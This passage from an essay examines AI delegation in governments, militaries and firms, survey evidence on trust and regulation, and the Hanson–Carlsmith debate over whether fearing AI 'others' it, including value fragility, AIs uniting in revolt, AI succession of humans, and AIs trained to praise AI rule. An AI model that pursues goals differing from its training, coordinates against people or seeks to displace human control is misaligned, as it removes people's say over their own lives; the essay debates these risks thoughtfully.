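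Britain could therefore keep this promise for fifty years while AI systems took over most of the work in its ministries. A rule requiring a named official to approve every decision to stop someone's benefits would forbid much more. It would also be harder to negotiate, since every country would have to change how its offices work.

### Delegation without public demand

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years to *agentic AI*, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and calls AI the government's "executive partner". The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it, so a minister who doubts a system has a career reason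 to install it anyway. The country's rulers also don't face competitive elections in which voters could object.

The first four agents were operating in May, according to Middle East AI News, and in June 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects to build their own. The early phases focused on work such as tax auditing and procurement. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that by August officials were also planning to use AI in making policy, and that a workshop for more than 100 of them had the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". In November the cabinet approved a strategy that includes training 80,000 employees and halving the time government operations take, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*.

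These are mostly targets and launches, which don't show how many decisions AI now makes without a person or how often officials overrule it. Half of all services also need not mean half of all authority, since sending a reminder to renew a licence and refusing someone a residence permit could each count as one service. The slogan, like Burnham's promise, would fit an arrangement in which people set the goals and AI decides individual cases.

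Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as a minister who would help keep corruption out of public contracts. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* describes an investigation by a network of journalists, which reported that prosecutors have since opened a major investigation into the state agency that developed Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Whatever prosecutors find, Diella's title is not evidence that software awards contracts. When a government describes how it uses AI, it can overstate either how much the AI decides or how much control people keep.

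Armed forces can delegate to AI with even less public discussion. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an AI-enabled system called Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, made by Palantir, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, which would make Maven a supervised tool. But the value of that supervision depends on how much time each officer has and what they can check.

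One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Nobody had asked voters how long an officer should spend on each target. A disaster might make voters demand an answer, as nuclear accidents did with reactors, but by then the armed forces may have built their plans around faster targeting.

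### How trust affects support for regulation

People's support for government restrictions on AI depends on whom they trust as well as what they fear. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 US adults in a 2023 AIMS survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowing AI development and 4.7 for banning some advanced forms of AI, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

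The researchers then estimated how support varied with each kind of trust, controlling for the other kinds and for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. The table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor. The second figure in each pair comes from a model that also controls for how risky people think AI is.

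| | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23, then +0.16 | +0.20, then +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27, then −0.14 | −0.11, then no clear link |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37, then −0.18 | −0.39, then −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Perceived risk matters most to support for slowing AI down. Someone who is one standard deviation more worried about harm from AI scores about three-quarters of a point higher on this measure. The same gap in trust in government goes with a difference of about a third of a point, before accounting for perceived risk.

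Without the adjustments, trust in governments had almost no correlation with support for either policy. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and that trust goes with wanting less regulation, which roughly offsets the positive link between government trust and support. Two of the three questions behind the government trust score also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the score partly measures confidence that regulation would work. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the link fell to 0.09 for both policies.

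People may fear AI but not ask for a law because they think the government couldn't enforce one. Support for regulation could also fall without any change in values if AI systems became more reliable and more trusted. The survey can't establish either effect, since it questioned everyone only once. For example, someone may say she distrusts AI companies because she already wants a ban. An earlier study, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that trust in governments, companies or other institutions did not predict support for developing AI. It asked about development rather than restriction, and it came before most people had used a chatbot.

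These scores also don't measure how much people care. Someone who strongly agrees with a ban in a survey may never vote, protest or write a letter because of it.

### What companies weigh

A company can put AI in charge of something without majority support. It decides by comparing what it would save with what it might lose. Suppose that a phone call to a bank costs $5 if a person answers it and $1 if an AI system does, a saving of $4. The system mishandles an extra 2% of calls, at $100 each, which adds an average of $2 a call. One call in 200 also drives away a customer who would have brought in $500 of profit, which adds another $2.50. The bank would lose 50 cents a call by automating, so it keeps its staff.

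If the extra mistakes fall to 1%, the losses drop to $3.50 and automation pays. Customers may dislike talking to a machine as much as before, but their dislike counts only as the $2.50 in the calculation, and only if they can switch to another bank. If a rival automates first and cuts its fees, the bank may also lose customers by keeping its human staff.

Competition can encourage companies to delegate work to AI even when it doesn't save money. According to the AI Security Institute's letter that Faisal describes, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, not counting shares. The company gains faster research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded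 at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Researchers chose to hand over those tasks, and the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of them. Even so, the figure doubled in seven months, and the public had few ways to affect it. People who use a chatbot can't tell whether a person or an agent ran the experiments behind it, so they can't reward a company for keeping people in charge.

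Legal liability gives companies a reason to supervise their AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. As long as courts take that view, companies will have to pay for their systems' mistakes. Laws that deny personhood to AI could give companies more reason to supervise their systems by making it harder to blame the machine.

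Staff can resist too, if they are hard to replace and act together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Call centre workers seldom have that much bargaining power, and programmers who like their coding agents may not want to resist.

Customers can make a company reconsider. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. A better assistant would satisfy customers who objected to bad answers but not those who wanted to speak to a person, and Klarna's decision alone doesn't show which group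 was larger.

### The taste for human work

Experiments can separate the two by keeping the work the same and changing only what people believe about who made it. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-generated paintings randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. People liked the paintings labelled as human-made more, and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more.

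*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports the same preference in six experiments with nearly 3,000 people. People valued art less when they believed AI had made it, even if they couldn't tell it from human work. They also valued it less when they believed a human and an AI had made it together. In art, at least, a preference for human work may favour people who work without AI over those who work in partnership with it.

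The preference for human-made art may weaken. Part of it could come from the novelty of AI art or its reputation as cheap, and people who grow up with AI art may not care about either. But Bellaiche and colleagues also found that the label's effect depended partly on the effort and story people saw in a painting. Better brushwork doesn't give a machine a life story, so that part of the preference could survive any technical advance. Ratings also show only what people say they accept, and someone who admires a hand-painted portrait may still buy a print that costs a tenth as much.

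Where the preference for human work lasts, it will protect some trades much better than others. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, yet people still watch humans play because they want to see people compete. A similar interest in human involvement could keep musicians, priests and nursery teachers in work. Few people care whether a human runs payroll or plans a parcel's route. Trades such as translation fall in between, since a reader may value a human translator's voice in a novel but not care who translated a dishwasher manual.

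Customers who want to be served by a human may not mind whether a human makes the decisions. A restaurant could employ cheerful waiters while an AI system set the menu, the prices and the waiters' hours. Customers would get the human service they wanted, but the waiters would have no say in how the restaurant ran. Customers' preference for humans can sustain partnership only if they want human judgement as well as human company, like the patients who insisted that a physician approve the diagnosis.

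People also need to be able to choose. A patient who wants a doctor to check every prescription can look for a clinic that offers it and may have to pay more. But someone who wants a person to decide their benefit claim can't take it to a different welfare office.

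## Are future humans any less alien to us than AIs?

People who insist on a human doctor or official often also want human descendants, rather than machines, to inherit the distant future, although they will never meet either. One common reason is the belief that descendants will share our values and machines may not. Hanson thinks this comparison is unfair. Human values have changed a great deal and will keep changing, so he expects our descendants to become very strange too. He thinks people who accept strange descendants but dread strange machines are "othering" the machines, treating them as outsiders because they seem different.

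### The argument in steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly like this:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons. They think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property. They also think AIs are more likely to have goals that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Both beliefs are false.
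3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

The usual example of a worthless goal is making as many paperclips as possible. A "paperclipper" is an agent that would turn the whole world into something of no value to anyone else.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Hanson supports it by arguing that AIs will resemble us more than people fear and future humans will resemble us less than people assume. The claim about future humans mainly concerns goals. If people in the year 3000 will want things we would find worthless, they are no better than AIs in that respect, but this hardly shows that AIs are safe to live with in 2040. To show that, Hanson relies on his claims about AIs and the laws that would restrain them.

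In Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, Hanson explains why he suspects partiality in people who worry about AI. They tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, similar to one another and good at coordinating a revolt, and to care less about what AIs might experience. People who favour their own race or nation hold similar sets of beliefs about outsiders.

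But a single factual belief could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that training gives AIs alien goals has a reason to expect deception and revolt, whatever they feel about machines. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can be a cause of othering and not only a result of it. A fear can also be justified even if prejudice contributes to it. Carlsmith imagines a man who, unlike other people, likes to murder, and that difference gives parents a good reason to keep their babies away from him.

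### Why AIs might resemble us

Hanson expects early AIs to share many human values, habits and ways of thinking, because companies build AI systems to do jobs that people do now, and customers and colleagues have to feel comfortable with these systems. He compares this to bringing up children. In Lantz's paraphrase, adults put children in situations where they have to act as if they held the adults' values, and eventually they do.

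Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and AIs that help to build new AIs will tend to pass these on. He compares fearing AIs to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space come to outnumber those who stayed. Nobody has settled in space yet, so the settlers would be our own descendants rather than an enemy.

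Hanson adds that natural selection favours loyalty to one's family, which spreads one's genes, but not loyalty to one's own generation at the expense of later ones. Aaronson replies that deciding which group we ought to favour takes moral reasoning, and that evolution can't settle it. Inheriting a people's culture also doesn't make someone their ally. Rome absorbed much of Greek culture, but the Greeks still had good reasons to resist Roman conquest.

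Carlsmith's main objection is that an AI can fit into a human economy without having values like ours. Suppose developers train a system to answer a bank's customers politely and correctly. The system might come to care about the customers, about high ratings, or about something nobody has thought of that happened to produce good answers during training. All three versions would behave alike at the bank, and would differ only when the system could do things its training never covered. The AI Security Institute's warning that nobody can yet guarantee a model will behave as intended gives this worry some support. The comparison with children doesn't remove the worry, because children have the same kind of brain as the adults who raise them.

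The resemblance may also be temporary. Hanson himself expects AI values to drift along with human values while AIs are a small part of the economy, and to drift with less human influence once AIs dominate it. He complains that people compare the strangest AIs of the far future with today's humans. A fair comparison would match early AIs with today's humans, and late AIs with what humans would have become by then. But that comparison helps his argument only if humans would have drifted about as far as the AIs.

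### What the ancients would make of us

Hanson, Katja Grace and Zvi Mowshowitz discussed how far human values can change. Lantz paraphrased the discussion and warns readers not to treat his version as direct quotation.

Grace suggested that many values are only means to an end and change easily, while core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little. Hanson replied that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us. Grace then suggested that human biology might limit what people can value, whereas an AI could value anything. Hanson answered that anthropology shows that people are highly adaptable.

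He also pressed her on whether people know their own values well enough to judge an AI's, since they can't tell whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money. Grace conceded this, but asked him to picture a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She was fairly sure that this world would lack whatever she cares about, even though she couldn't say exactly what that was. This is a strong reply, because people can often recognise that something is worthless without having a theory of value, just as they can tell that a phone book isn't a good novel without being able to explain what makes a novel good.

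Grace thought AIs would lack conscious experience. Hanson thought this would be cheap to supply, because customers would pay more for AIs that seem to have feelings, and the easiest way to make an AI seem to have feelings might be to give it real ones. Grace suspected that people might prefer machine cooks and chauffeurs that feel nothing.

Mowshowitz thought most ancient people would come to endorse our values, but Hanson wanted to separate values from abilities. A visitor from ancient Egypt would probably admire our long lives and comfortable houses, but that wouldn't mean they approved of how we treat our parents. The disagreement is partly about how generally to describe values. The ethnographic records from 60 societies support Mowshowitz on general rules, such as helping relatives. Hanson's examples, such as respect for elders, are more specific, and he may well be right about those.

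People today can ask themselves whether they would accept ancient values. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, even though they wouldn't be his own. He might reject a few other past cultures, but most seemed acceptable to him. Hanson asked whether most futures should then be acceptable too. Mowshowitz said no, because he thought particular features of biological humans had made past societies acceptable.

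One view is that human values can change a great deal and still stay within a range that most humans could live with. This is a better reason to trust future humans over AIs than the claim that values hardly change, which is hard to believe given how attitudes to slavery and marriage have changed. But future societies may fall outside the range of past ones. People may eventually be able to edit their children's genes and turn off their own boredom, which nobody could do in 2000 BC.

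Hanson also accused people of applying a double standard by demanding much more conformity from AIs than from their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz answered that he would be very confused and upset if his grandchildren were as different as he expects AIs to be. If so, he is applying the same standard to both but expects AIs to be more different. He then asked how bad AIs would have to be before Hanson regretted their creation. Hanson replied that he would have to prefer a world in which humanity lived on for some years without them and then went extinct. He finds such judgements very hard, though a future of complete uniformity would disappoint him.

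### The Greek test

Hanson's appeal to history is attractive. We are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us, so perhaps we shouldn't force ours on our descendants.

Carlsmith thinks that our being glad the Greeks didn't make us more Greek proves very little, because almost anyone would be glad that they exist rather than someone with different values. If a terrible mistake led to a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that nobody had stopped it. The relevant question is whether *the Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like them.

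Future humans could be less alien to us than AIs. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone could have explained to him why it is wrong. In that case, abolition was a change he would have endorsed, and preventing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. His example would then be a reason to leave our descendants free to improve on us.

Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning has had little influence on how values change. He suggests that the Greeks would dislike many of our values even after reflection, yet he wants us to leave the future alone, as they did. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect the future to horrify them, even if they fully understand it. Carlsmith says this is a reason to take more care over what the future values. If a shipping company learned that its human captains drift off course as badly as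 its autopilots, it would have reason to keep checking on the autopilots and to check on the captains too.

People can take care over future values without freezing present ones, by leaving room for changes that they would accept on reflection. They can also influence which people come to exist without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards another button, which instead creates Bill, who follows moral rules. Sally never exists, so nobody has tampered with her mind. Carlsmith adds that current AI training raises much more serious concerns about brainwashing, because developers reshape a system that already exists.

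Hanson has better replies than the appeal to our gladness, including one about the harms of control. He told Grace that trying to reduce the risk of unwelcome descendants was neither feasible nor fair, and asked her to imagine people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Preventing large changes in values might take a world government, which could do more damage than the changes. But this objection applies mainly to sweeping control. It doesn't give parents a reason to stop teaching their children honesty, or developers a reason to stop testing their systems' goals.

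His other reply is that he would not be horrified, because he cares about the future in much broader terms. In an interview published as Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson says it isn't very important to him that the future share all his cultural values. He wants there to be many more lives, about as content or meaningful as most human lives have been. This makes his position consistent, but it won't reassure people who value something more specific. Someone who wants there to be human families in the year 3000 would lose what they care about in a future that satisfies Hanson.

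### If value is fragile, humans are dangerous too

Arguments about dangerous AI often start from the idea that *value is fragile*, meaning that a future can lose almost all its worth if it lacks one of the things that matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gives boredom as an example. Beings who want pleasure but never get bored might repeat one perfect experience forever.

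Small differences in values matter most under *extreme optimisation*, when a very powerful agent pushes the world as far as it can towards a single goal. Suppose that Anna thinks a good life needs both pleasure and contact with reality, while Ben adds the two together and gives pleasure slightly more weight. If *p* is the amount of pleasure and *r* the amount of contact with reality, then

Anna's score = √(p × r)

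Ben's score = p + 0.9r

Suppose also that whoever takes control has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and contact with reality.

| Situation | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life, with 10 of each | 10 | 19 |
| A new policy raises both to 12 | 12 | 22.8 |
| Anna controls everything and chooses 50 of each | 50 | 95 |
| Ben controls everything and chooses only pleasure | 0 | 100 |
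| Each controls half, scored separately and added | 25 | 97.5 |

In ordinary politics, Anna and Ben would be allies, since both support the new policy. If Ben took complete control, Anna would lose everything she values, while Ben would lose only 5% of his best possible score if she took complete control. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that how much a person loses under someone else's control depends on the form of their values as well as on how far apart the two people are.

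In his next essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why this worry should apply only to AIs. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss inside a simulation, two of Yudkowsky's examples of futures without value. If they still wanted this after reflection, they would be paperclippers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups agree on many everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it.

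Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects beliefs but not goals, which casts doubt on the reply that reflection would bring humans' values together. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will see the bridge fall down, but nothing comparable happens to someone with strange goals. If reflection can therefore lead AIs to almost any values, it isn't clear what would keep humans' values similar. Humans start out much closer to each other than to AIs, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to end up with similar values. The worry even extends to one's own future self, since falling in love or reading a book might change someone's values slightly.

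Hanson (2025) makes a similar point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, but treats it as a refutation of an argument in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he paraphrases the argument, we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it has more power, so powerful AIs will probably want strange things and kill us to get them. Hanson says this proves too much, because culture and natural selection also train human descendants. If we divide any changed descendants into a small "us" and a large "them", the same reasoning would predict that the large group will kill the small one.

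He also suspects that we can learn something about later desires from training. In the comments, Falk Lieder agrees, arguing that a taste for ice cream was a predictable result of evolving to seek energy-rich food. Erich Grunewald replies that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasteries in this way. Both could be right, so developers might foresee some of an AI's unwanted goals and miss others.

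Carlsmith doesn't accept that everyone else is a paperclipper. He thinks many humans would do far better with unlimited power than a machine that wanted paperclips. He concludes instead that much of the danger comes from imagining any agent with complete control. People with different values live together partly because nobody can impose their ideal world on everyone else. In the table, sharing power preserves half of what Anna could have had.

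Dividing power among many AIs wouldn't be enough to protect humans. If one AI wanted staples and another wanted drawing pins, they might trade peacefully and leave nothing for humans. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, which is much less than total control.

### Is every newcomer a threat?

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay points out that ordinary population growth also adds people who don't share our values. In a world of 8 billion people, the average person has a tenth of the relative power they would have in a world of 800 million. Yet the reader doubts that anyone would be better off in the smaller world, even from a selfish point of view. The same might be true of a world with 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs.

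The objection works well against the idea that any new agent with different values makes us worse off, because newcomers also bake bread, invent medicines and buy what we sell. But most human newcomers care at least a little about others and keep promises when nobody is watching. A tenfold increase in population would be far less welcome if all the new people were willing to cheat whenever they could get away with it. The reader also concedes that things could go badly if the AIs were warlike, poorly integrated into our culture or united against humans.

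People disagree about whether AIs would unite. Clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they want different things and don't see themselves as one group. One commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay argued that AIs might be just as divided, and that an AI planning a revolt would risk exposure each time it told another AI. Someone else replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably well behaved, and that if they aren't, the result for humans could be the same as if the AIs had united.

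Newborn humans also arrive slowly and without power. Existing adults have about two decades to teach them, and the new generation takes decades more to replace the old one. A company with enough computers could add millions of copies of one AI system in far less time, and the copies might all share the same flaw. Hanson isn't sure why clock time should matter, rather than how much time the fastest minds experience. Clock time matters to people alive now because they need it to notice a mistake and agree on a response.

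### Nobody chose the present

Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on an online forum as bgarfinkel, doubts that humanity controls its future now. People imply that it does when they say that AI could make humanity lose that control. But no one decided that complex states would arise, that slavery would become common or that the modern world would replace what came before it. As long as competition is fierce or values drift at random, no generation really chooses what comes next.

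He suggests more precise worries, such as that people might have unusually little influence over their own lives or be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Humanity might also miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things permanently, although missing it would be a loss only if the generation settling them would have chosen well. All of this could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted. The Baruch Plan, an early attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control, failed because of politics rather than any fault in the technology.

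Garfinkel separates how much choice people have about a change from how good its outcome is. He thinks AI could lead to a much worse outcome by our standards than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers. He argues that human biology at least strongly inclines people towards certain values, while AI systems need not share those inclinations. Anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and very bad values therefore has good reason to focus on AI.

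Shared biology is the best reason to reject Hanson's claim that future humans and AIs are equally alien to us. However much customs change, people with human bodies will probably still feel pain, need sleep and get attached to the children they raise. But biology only loosely limits how much people can change. Garfinkel guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did, and human biology hardly changed over that period. The limit would also weaken if people redesigned their own biology. Hanson expects genetic engineering to widen the range of human values, and digital copies of human brains might change even faster.

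### Partners or successors

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that peace with AIs doesn't require them to share our values. He says people have learned to keep peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The two sides only have to be similar enough to predict each other's behaviour and translate what the other says. This approach would suit a partnership in which AIs have legal standing.

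Aaronson wasn't convinced that law is enough. Hanson had compared living with AIs to moving abroad, and said a family should ask about the legal system rather than whether the locals share its values. Aaronson asked him to consider a Jewish family wondering whether to move back to Europe in the 1930s. Even if a country's laws were acceptable when they arrived, its culture could have warned them that the laws might change. Carlsmith has a similar concern that laws protecting humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the power to enforce them.

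Hanson doesn't expect a partnership of equals to last. He told an Info-Tech Research Group interviewer that farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, and that members of an old world should join the new one as best they can. He thinks of AIs as heirs who, like grandchildren, should be free to use their inheritance in ways the giver would dislike. On this view, partnership is a stage before AIs succeed humans, and humans keep a meaningful say only while they hold enough wealth and power.

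Carlsmith's position supports a partnership in which no party, human or AI, can take everything. The AI wouldn't need values identical to ours, just as human colleagues don't, but people would have to keep enough power to refuse its proposals. The same limits would apply to the AI's owners. A perfectly obedient AI is a supervised tool, but it would still be dangerous if it let one person rule everyone else.

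Partnership with AIs or with other people makes little sense for someone who takes the fragility argument to its extreme and trusts nobody else's values. Garfinkel's version of the problem is easier to act on, because people can check now whether an arrangement leaves them with influence over their own lives. A patient whose doctor uses AI but still listens to her objections has some influence. Someone who loses his benefits and can't find anyone with the power to reverse that has very little, whether an official or a machine made the decision.

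## Would later acceptance show that partnership was right?

Suppose that by 2100 autonomous AI systems share most decisions with officials, doctors and managers, and that nearly everyone is happy with this. People who opposed the change in 2026 may then look as mistaken as the opponents of life insurance look now. Whether they were mistaken depends on why people in 2100 approve, because people can be content even with very little influence over their own lives.

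### What later people would know

People in 2100 would have decades of experience that nobody has today. People today can only guess whether a prescribing system will miss unusual illnesses, but people in 2100 could count the missed cases. They would also know how often humans overruled the systems and what happened as a result. If they disagree with people today about facts like these, they are more likely to be right.

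They might also have learned something about morality. In 1750 many people thought slavery was normal, and now almost everyone rejects it. This looks like learning because we can give reasons for the change that don't depend on when we were born. Slavery caused terrible suffering, and the racial theories that people used to defend it were false. Enslaved people also objected at the time, so a survey of free people's values in 1750 would have left out those with the most at stake. These reasons show that abolition was right, and our approval adds little to them. If people in 2100 are right about AI, they should be able to give reasons of the same kind.

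One successful change doesn't show that values generally improve. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that we judge modern values by standards we got from modern society, so history looks like progress. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, prevailing values might now be more authoritarian, and people might see that as progress too.

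MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds that developers had designed to enjoy serving people and never complain. So the humans and AI systems in a partnership might all say they were satisfied, but the AI systems' answers might only show how developers had built them.

### Contentment without a choice

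An *adaptive preference* is one that someone forms by adjusting to the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't have them. Yet if satisfying people's wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would do no harm. Elster argues that if people could adapt to anything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

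Suppose a town replaces its last clinic staffed by human doctors with an AI clinic, and twenty years later few residents miss the old one. The AI clinic may be better, or residents may have stopped wanting something they can't get. A satisfaction survey wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two objections to adaptive preferences. Elster objects that they are not autonomous, while Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen are concerned with what people lack. A woman who has never had enough food or clean water may not complain, but she is still badly off. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as a widely cited reason not to treat happiness as the measure of wellbeing.

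Nussbaum's objection requires a standard for what people need that doesn't depend on what they say they want. Such a standard is easy to defend for food, because hunger damages the body in any century, but harder to defend for having a say in decisions. People in 2100 might reply that nobody needs to approve their own tax assessment, and that people in 2026 thought they needed to only because their tax offices were bad.

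Adapting can also be sensible. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming hasn't deceived herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and proposes using people's own appraisals of their preferences to distinguish these from sour grapes. This test works for the runner, who remembers running and can say what she has gained and lost, but it works less well for someone who has never met a human doctor and so can't make that comparison from experience.

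### Shaping the people who will judge

Present people could also shape their successors' values deliberately. C. S. Lewis feared this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith examines in an essay on AI and control over future values. Lewis argued that every new power over nature is also a power that some people have over others, including people not yet born. Eventually one generation might learn to decide what all later ones would value. Its successors might have wonderful machines, but the people who shaped their values, whom Lewis called "conditioners", would already have determined how they would use them.

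C. S. Lewis contrasted conditioners, who shape the values of later people, with traditional teachers, who passed on a morality they believed also bound themselves. He compared the teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. If conditioners made later people like being ruled by machines, that liking would hardly justify the conditioners' choice.

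Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Lewis held that influencing people's values is tyranny unless an objective morality guides it, but if there is no such morality, ordinary parents are tyrants too. A small child has no settled values for a parent to consult, so any upbringing helps to create the child's values. Carlsmith also denies that people are less free because someone chose to create people with the values they have. They can still think, choose and change their minds, just like people whose values came from chance.

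However, a person can freely and sincerely like an arrangement without that being good evidence for it. If a government selects or trains people to love its policies, their approval shows how well the selection or training worked. The Greek test has the same weakness.

Carlsmith offers some ways to tell acceptable influence from conditioning. It matters whether people consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. The method also matters, because presenting someone with an argument is very different from altering their brain directly. A school that explains the case for and against AI judges would do better by these standards than one where an AI tutor quietly praises AI judges for twelve years.

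Lewis's worry applies equally to people who want to keep AI subordinate. A generation that taught its children to dread machines, and made its restrictions impossible to repeal, would also be ruling its successors.

### Binding a later self

Sometimes it seems right to restrict one's own future choices. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist who wants to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to.

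In middle age he does ask. A person who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it. But his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and this older, cynical man can't speak for him. Parfit thinks this makes sense if a person's life is like the history of a nation. Historians can treat medieval and modern England as successive nations because the connections between them are weak, and a person can likewise have successive selves.

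Parfit distinguishes this from asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you plead for them. The friend can refuse because addiction impairs your judgement, whereas the Russian is thinking clearly and has different ideals. Approval of AI in 2100 could be like either case. People might depend on a system so heavily that they can't think clearly about losing it, or they might have thought carefully and come to value different things.

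The Russian's example gives only limited support for one generation binding its successors. He restricts his own later self, but a generation would be restricting other people without their agreement. Parfit even thinks it plausible that someone making a promise can bind only their present self. But the Russian is also protecting the peasants from his later self. A constitution that guarantees everyone an appeal to a human judge could similarly protect a future minority from a majority that no longer cares about such appeals. Protecting that minority is a better reason to bind later people than wanting one's own tastes to survive.

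### Giving present and later people a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may value different things. He argues that the present self should decide by taking a weighted average of their values. The weights are partly up to the chooser, but Pettigrew thinks that other selves normally deserve some weight, and that a self may deserve more if the decision affects it especially strongly or if it made sacrifices for the others.

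We can apply the same method to generations. Suppose that present people value an arrangement with AI at −4, compared with doing without it, and that later people who live under it will value it at +6. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to later people, the combined value is

(1 − w) × (−4) + w × 6 = 10w − 4

The arrangement passes when *w* is greater than 0.4. With equal weights it scores +1. If present people count three times as much as later people, it scores −1.5 and fails. If the present generation and four later ones all count equally, *w* is 0.8 and it passes easily. When distant generations count equally, they will nearly always determine the result.

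The flaw is that the arrangement may itself produce the +6. Suppose that if society rejects the arrangement, later people will keep present values and also rate it at −4. Then whichever choice society makes, the people who live with the result will think the choice was correct.

The formula even rewards stronger influence. If later people value the arrangement at *A*, the weight they need is 4 / (4 + *A*):

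| Later people's valuation | Weight they need for the arrangement to pass |
|---|---|
| +6 | 40% |
| +12 | 25% |
| +36 | 10% |
| +96 | 4% |

A company that could make people adore its system would need hardly any concern for the future to justify installing it.

### Trying to repair the test

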